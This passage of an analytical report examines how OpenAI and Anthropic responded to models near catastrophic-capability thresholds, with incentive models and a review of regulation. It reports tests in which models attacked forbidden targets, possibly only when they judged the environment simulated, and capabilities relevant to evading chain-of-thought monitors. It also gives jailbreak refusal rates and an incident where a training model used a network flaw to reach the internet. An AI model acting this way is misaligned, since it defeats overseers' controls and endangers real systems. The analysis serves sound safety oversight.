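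OpenAI's own test had been more reassuring. It placed a tempting but forbidden target beside a nearly impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack the target in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to the system card acknowledging that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

AISI's result also has a weakness, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacked only when it correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on a live network. AISI was still investigating this and pointed out that models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

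In separate tests, AISI measured abilities that could help a model evade monitoring. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also followed instructions about what to put in its chain of thought 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI had limited time, did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and warned that familiar problems might have inflated the 31-minute figure.

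### Release with restrictions

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first said that it could not rule out Critical. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to defenders it had vetted through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to the system card, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of an attack under its standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, with the same weights. It helped vetted users every time they asked it to find and fix flaws.

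The standard version refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting past the model's own refusals within eight attempts, which is why OpenAI also runs classifiers outside the model. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and OpenAI added countermeasures.

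OpenAI also monitors for unauthorised behaviour when customers use Astra, but for some API requests it can only send an alert and cannot automatically stop the conversation. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

All these restrictions apply to people using the hosted model. To guard against theft, OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened access to them, but its public description of these controls doesn't specify what kind of attacker they are meant to stop. A state intelligence service would have strong reasons to want a model that can break into a hardened browser in under two days. The largest open question about the release is whether OpenAI could keep such a service from stealing the weights.

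### Disagreement over the response

OpenAI defends its handling of Astra by saying that it disclosed the possible crossing within a day, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and accepted substantial costs. It also argued in *Path to Astra* that developers need to be willing to slow down when their protections are insufficient. The early disclosure deserves credit, since OpenAI could have stayed silent until it was sure.

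The most relevant criticism, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), predates Astra. It found the new framework more sensible than the old one and welcomed its attention to models acting against their developer's wishes inside the company. But the framework's sections on safeguards generally did not say how much assurance a safeguard had to provide, so AI Lab Watch thought the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Astra supports this criticism, because OpenAI had promised safeguards that would "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its own leadership decided, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, that the safeguards met that standard. The full report behind the decision is not public, partly because it could help attackers.

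Who was doing this work is also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, just before Astra's results came in. OpenAI says the team remains.

### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching the critical thresholds described in it. OpenAI stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

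OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework since. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that on 29 October OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a separate document that describes how its models should behave. A week later, OpenAI rated a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical. The model was built to find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI released it only to selected customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla has begun releasing fixes.

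OpenAI has since described new procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). It divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. It also now uses safety cases and trains frontier models without live internet access. The post cites GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back over its conduct rather than its capabilities, as an example of waiting until a model meets the company's standards.

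The controls introduced in August had by then failed at least once. On 20 September a model in training used a flaw in the network's configuration to get limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of the November post. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much faster than the August procedure, but staff still have to notice the problem before they can give the order.

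For biology, OpenAI has started preparing before any model reaches Critical. It is working through four scenarios in which an expert uses a model to develop a new pathogen. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to identify which abilities to test for and which safeguards it might need. Astra stayed below the provisional Critical line on all four current tests. If a later model reaches Critical before OpenAI has specified those safeguards, the 2025 framework would again require OpenAI to halt development.

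## Why the incentives work against costly responses

When Opus 4 and Astra may have crossed dangerous-capability thresholds, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards and then released the models. Deleting or shelving a model costs a developer far more than adding safeguards. The developer would pay the whole cost and receive only a small part of the benefit, so it may refuse even when everyone else would be better off.

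### Private cost and public benefit

Let V be the value a developer gives up by deleting or shelving a model. Most of V is future income and a lead over rivals, since the money spent on training is gone either way. Let p be the probability that keeping the model leads to a catastrophe, and H the harm the catastrophe would do. Deleting or shelving the model is better for society whenever the expected harm, pH, exceeds V. But most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. If the developer bears only a share s of it, through lawsuits and lost business for example, it gains from deleting or shelving the model only when s × pH exceeds V.

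Suppose that V is $2 billion, p is 1% and H is $1 trillion. The expected harm is then $10 billion, five times what the developer would give up. If the developer bears 5% of the harm, its own expected loss is only $500 million, so it makes more money by keeping the model. Giving up the model would be in its interest only if it bore more than 20% of the harm.

A rival may build an equally dangerous model anyway. If this happens with probability r, and either model would lead to the same catastrophe, acting reduces the expected harm by only (1 − r) × pH.

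| Chance that a rival builds it anyway (r) | Expected harm prevented | Developer's 5% share | Would society want the developer to act? | Does the developer gain by acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 billion | $500 million | Yes | No |
| 50% | $5 billion | $250 million | Yes | No |
| 80% | $2 billion | $100 million | Indifferent | No |
| 90% | $1 billion | $50 million | No | No |

A developer that calls its own restraint pointless because rivals will carry on may be right about misuse by customers but wrong about theft. An attacker refused by one company can switch to a rival's service, so the refusal prevents little. But each company's copy of a dangerous model is another that could be stolen, so deleting one reduces the danger even if the rival keeps its own.

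The same arithmetic explains why companies readily accept cheaper measures. If filters cost $300 million and remove 80% of the expected harm, the developer's share of the harm avoided is $400 million, so it installs them. Deletion would then remove the remaining $2 billion of expected harm, but the developer's share of that is only $100 million.

### What the calculation leaves out

V includes only the developer's loss. Customers lose something too, and a model that finds software flaws may protect people who never use it, so society should sometimes keep a model even when pH exceeds V.

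Nobody knows p or H either. If p were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected harm would be $1 billion and society would want the developer to keep the model. Outsiders cannot distinguish someone who honestly holds the lower estimate from someone who is ignoring the risk for money.

The calculation also treats a company as one actor that cares only about money, but its executives and their families could die in the worst catastrophes, and many employees care about harm to strangers. A company that breaks a promise may also lose staff, customers and political goodwill. If that loss is C, the company acts when s × pH + C exceeds V. In the example with no rival, C would have to be more than $1.5 billion for the company to act. Much of the argument over voluntary policies is about whether C can be that large.

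### Promises made while they are cheap

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described how a government's plan can be the best one when it is announced but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. One of the paper's examples is a flood plain. A government that wants to keep people from building there can announce that it will never pay for flood defences. Once people have built houses, however, protecting them is the better choice, and people who foresee this will build.

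A company can gain by promising to shelve a dangerous model and later lose by keeping that promise. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance of having to give up a model worth $2 billion. The promise has an expected cost of $200 million, so it is worth making if it brings $300 million of goodwill from recruits, customers and regulators. Once the dangerous model exists, keeping the promise costs the full $2 billion, and the company has already received much of the goodwill.

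Keeping Anthropic's promise came to look more burdensome, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the writing of version 3.0. He writes that by February 2026 the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that, within two years, it would reach thresholds that called for protecting the weights against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do that in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting the company's products so severely that the effect would be similar.

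Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to prefer rules to discretion and make the rules hard to change. A company's own policy is only a weak version of this, because the company that would lose out by following the rule can still rewrite it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Changing the policy does involve some friction, since Karnofsky began pushing for the new version a year before it appeared.

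### Racing

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled competition between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams try to build the first transformative AI, and each chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. A team that would prefer to be careful takes less care, because its care achieves nothing if a more reckless team wins.

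"Racing to the Precipice" finds that extra teams can raise the danger, as can greater enmity, meaning how bad each team thinks it would be for another to win. More surprisingly, the danger also rises as teams learn more about one another's progress, because a leader that knows its lead is small also knows that caution could lose it the race.

The assumption that one team wins everything is too strong for a market in which several companies sell comparable models, but those companies still face competitive pressure. Nick Joseph told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that commercial pressure had been strong since ChatGPT, though he could not say how much any one competitor added. He also opposed calls for an immediate pause, arguing that the companies most worried about safety would join and the less careful ones would carry on.

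Racing can also make a developer's expectation that its rivals will continue self-fulfilling. If three developers each keep a dangerous model because they expect the other two to do so, all three predict correctly, even though the danger would have gone if none had kept theirs. Some company policies encourage this reasoning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the policies of twelve companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors. It warns that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

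### Who decides how hard to test

A developer loses V only if it finds that its model is dangerous, and it decides how thoroughly to test for dangerous capabilities. This gives it a conflict of interest over elicitation.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has passed its threshold, and another month of testing would raise the chance of detecting this from 50% to 90%. The extra month then has a 4% chance of revealing a crossing that would otherwise be missed. If the developer has promised to shelve such a model, and the earlier figures apply to it, the month costs the developer $80 million in expected value and saves it $20 million as its share of the harm. Society gains $320 million after subtracting the developer's loss. The developer does better by skipping the extra month, even before counting the cost of the testers' time.

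These incentives can affect the result without anyone lying. A team can call its prompts good enough, or move its best researchers back to work on the next model. When Rob Wiblin pointed out how much discretion testers have, Joseph told 80,000 Hours that the criticism was valid and that the policy relied heavily on people applying it in good faith. He thought whistleblower protection and public discussion would help, but strict requirements would ultimately need regulation.

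A company has a stronger motive to stop early when the response it promised would do it more harm. Karnofsky describes this from inside Anthropic, where he says that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Such first-hand testimony is rare, but it also supports the change he was defending.

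Most companies' policies contain few checks on this conflict. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. The scores are based on what companies put in writing, so a company whose practices are better than its documents would score too low.

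### How a release condition can help safety

Joseph told 80,000 Hours that policies like Anthropic's can direct the same commercial pressure toward safety work. If a company may not release a model until its safeguards work, its safety teams face the same pressure as its product teams, and the company has a financial reason to give them what they need. It will spend more on safeguards when the release is worth more. Joseph said that someone from a safety team asked him about once a week when Anthropic would reach the next danger level, because that was the team's deadline. About 8% of Anthropic's staff then worked on security.

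Later evidence supports this. Karnofsky credits the policy for Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse. Researchers could design a filter on their own, but other teams had to build it into the company's products, keep its cost down, deal with customers it wrongly blocked and get outside partners to use it too. He doubts that so many busy people would have cooperated without a public target. Anthropic also reports that it met this standard at a reasonable cost.

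The effect on security was more mixed. Karnofsky thinks the policy increased spending on security, but worries that the focus on model weights and on limiting outgoing data drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements. In a comment on his post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, questioned even the success with filters. He guessed that it would take about ten hours to get past any current model's safeguards, though he said he had thought about the question for only about five hours.

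Breaking the policy would also have met resistance inside the company. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that he would refuse to train a model in breach of it, and that his own team would refuse if he ordered them to. Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report, and it updates the board every quarter on these reports. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

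Wiblin was less confident in formal structures. He said OpenAI's nonprofit board appeared to control that company until a crisis in which the wishes of staff, and perhaps of investors, effectively overruled it. Joseph agreed that a company also needs a culture in which people take the rules seriously. All these checks protect better against breaches of the current policy than against changes the company makes to it through the proper procedure.

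### Joseph's answers on impossible security and falling behind

A release condition helps only if the company can meet it. Wiblin asked about a case where the policy required Anthropic to protect a model against the most capable states, which nobody knew how to do. He expected the company would have to choose between pausing for months or years and weakening the policy, and he thought the pressure to weaken it would be powerful.

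Joseph told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic should pause in that case and put all its effort into safety and security, with outside experts if necessary. If that failed, it should tell governments and other companies that the danger was serious and imminent. He added that people don't have to follow their incentives, and that Wiblin could probably have earned more in another job.

Wiblin pressed Joseph on whether Anthropic would have to take the risk or become irrelevant if the government did nothing and less careful companies moved ahead. Joseph said that security always trades off against productivity and that Anthropic would not demand zero risk. Beyond that, he accepted that the company might fall behind. A company can fail in many ways, such as by building worse models, and the policy deliberately added another.

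The policy also had an exception for cases where a competitor was moving ahead without equivalent safeguards. Joseph called this a last resort for an extreme race and said Anthropic did not intend to use it merely because the company was losing commercially.

His answers relied on a prediction that by the time a model was really dangerous, a company could make the danger clear and tangible to everyone, and that no government would want to have allowed a disaster. By 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its evidence was too ambiguous for this, because its quick biology tests could no longer show that the risk was low and could not show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but found that stronger models become available before such studies finish.

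### What happened to the pause commitment

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that general commitment. Anthropic also made new recommendations for the industry, but says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

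The new policy still requires a delay in two situations, both involving a model that could dramatically accelerate research:

- Anthropic is clearly in the lead with such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

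Neither condition covers a race against a capable competitor with weak safeguards, when the pressure to continue is strongest. Anthropic may then go ahead on the grounds that its own model adds little to the risk from others. If this argument is a major factor in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the accompanying risk report. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with those of competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

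In version 3.4, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which gives outsiders some idea of its intentions but doesn't oblige it to pause.

In November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for AI's contribution to research, which version 3.4 uses to define a highly capable model. The duty to delay now depends on whether Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. This would be hard to establish because OpenAI's recent models are near the frontier.

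### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's defence

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the higher levels required security that one company could hardly achieve alone. It pointed out that RAND considered the highest security level impossible at the time without help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher standards so that it easily met them, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

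Anthropic also made a version of the argument about r. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Karnofsky goes further and says that binding unilateral commitments were never a good idea. He expects a long period in which a company can't show that its models are safe or convince others that they are dangerous. He argues that a pause then would look like "crying wolf" and might help competitors raise money and recruit staff. He allows that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance.

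His other main argument is that dropping the requirement to pause encourages honesty, because a company then has less reason to avoid finding a dangerous ability. Anthropic's declaration in November is some evidence for this. Under version 2.2, a similar threshold would have required at least security against state-level theft, so admitting to a crossing would have been much more expensive. Removing the penalty makes an overshoot easier to report, but it also removes an obligation to deal with it.

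Karnofsky did not believe that any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI's pauses over Astra later that year are only a partial counterexample, because they lasted weeks and he was considering a pause of years.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In his comment on Karnofsky's post, Habryka called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to its thresholds. He cited an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, dismissed a critic who thought the conditions for a pause were unclear. Employees had also told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka had replied that this protection was unachievable and that Anthropic would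 change the standard before it had to meet it.

Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that many people still understood the policy as a commitment to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Habryka agrees that the old security standard was unworkable and says that Karnofsky has been consistent about it.

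Karnofsky and Habryka are partly answering different questions, and both can be right. Karnofsky mostly defends the new policy as better than the old one, while Habryka objects that people had relied on the old one. Anthropic had the power to revise the policy, so it followed its own procedure. But a company that publicly commits not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards, then withdraws the commitment as it gets close to building them, has broken a promise in the ordinary sense.

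It is harder to say whether incentives caused the change. Anthropic made the promise when it required little sacrifice and withdrew it as the sacrifice came closer, which is what time inconsistency predicts. A company that had learned in good faith that its targets were impossible would have done much the same. But impossibility explains only part of the change, because Anthropic also dropped its promise to delay development if it missed targets it considered achievable. Karnofsky argues that embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews still provide a strong incentive, and that very rigid penalties can force a company to pursue the wrong goal. He calls the strength of the new arrangement an open question.

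Version 3.0 shows that a company can remove a burdensome obligation before the event that would trigger it, so outsiders may never learn whether it would have kept its promise. This was not a case of a developer finding a dangerous model and refusing to act. Karnofsky did not think that catastrophic risk from current models was high.

### What outside evaluators and auditors can change

Outside evaluators leave the people who would lose out from a positive result with less control over how thorough the testing is. By publishing what they find, they can also make the consequences of a breach worse for the developer. They don't directly reduce V or increase s.

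Anthropic requires an outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewer. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they can publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. That criticism can embarrass the company, but reviewers can't block a decision, which the chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy normally make.

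Independent reviewers are also hard to find. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. An evaluator that hopes for a donation has an incentive to be lenient, even if it holds no shares.

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside audit of whether it followed its main procedures, which makes it riskier to ignore a rule quietly. But the audit doesn't cover whether the outcome was safe, and a company that lowers its standards through the proper procedure will still pass. Stelling and colleagues found that most policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, which leaves an auditor little to check.

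### Liability and its upper limit

Liability raises s by making the developer pay for harm to others. A large company might be able to pay in full for a $5 billion accident, and its interests would then match society's. But a company with $100 billion could pay at most 10% of the cost of the $1 trillion catastrophe. Its expected loss would be $1 billion, still only half of V. Liability is therefore weakest for the disasters that capability thresholds are mainly meant to prevent. In the extreme case, lawsuits would not help if everyone were dead, as Wiblin told 80,000 Hours listeners.

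A government could require developers to buy insurance, or charge them for the risk before any harm occurs. Either would make them pay while they still had the money. But setting the price requires an estimate of p that nobody can yet make with confidence.

### Coordinated pauses

An agreement to pause together lowers r because rivals stop too, and it lowers V because customers can't move to a more capable competitor. If V fell from $2 billion to $400 million in the example, the developer would gain by pausing even though it would bear only 5% of the harm.

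Each company must still be able to check that the others have stopped, since one that carried on in secret would gain a large lead. Karnofsky sees a deeper obstacle, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, every company would prefer a joint pause to a race, and only a lack of trust prevents it. If he is right, better promises between companies will not be enough, and someone with authority over all of them has to impose the pause.

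### Legal powers over companies and models

A law can make a breach more expensive or take the decision away from the developer. California's SB 53 mainly does the first. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, including for models used internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The maximum fine is 0.05% of V in the example. Because the developer writes the rules it can be fined for breaking, it can also reduce its exposure by promising less.

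New York's RAISE Act also requires companies to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic says it addresses these laws' requirements through public documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. A regulator may therefore be unable to enforce a promise in the company's better-known scaling policy.

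The EU AI Act goes further. As adopted in 2024, it allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, which is at least comparable to V. The original timetable gave the Commission these powers from August 2026.

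Withdrawing a model from the European market would protect against misuse by customers there, but it would not remove the weights from a data centre in another country or stop the developer's staff from using the model. A model that passes a threshold during training may not be on any market. To deal with such a model, a regulator would need authority over possession as well as sale, including the power to order the developer to secure the weights, stop internal use and, if no storage were safe enough, delete the weights.
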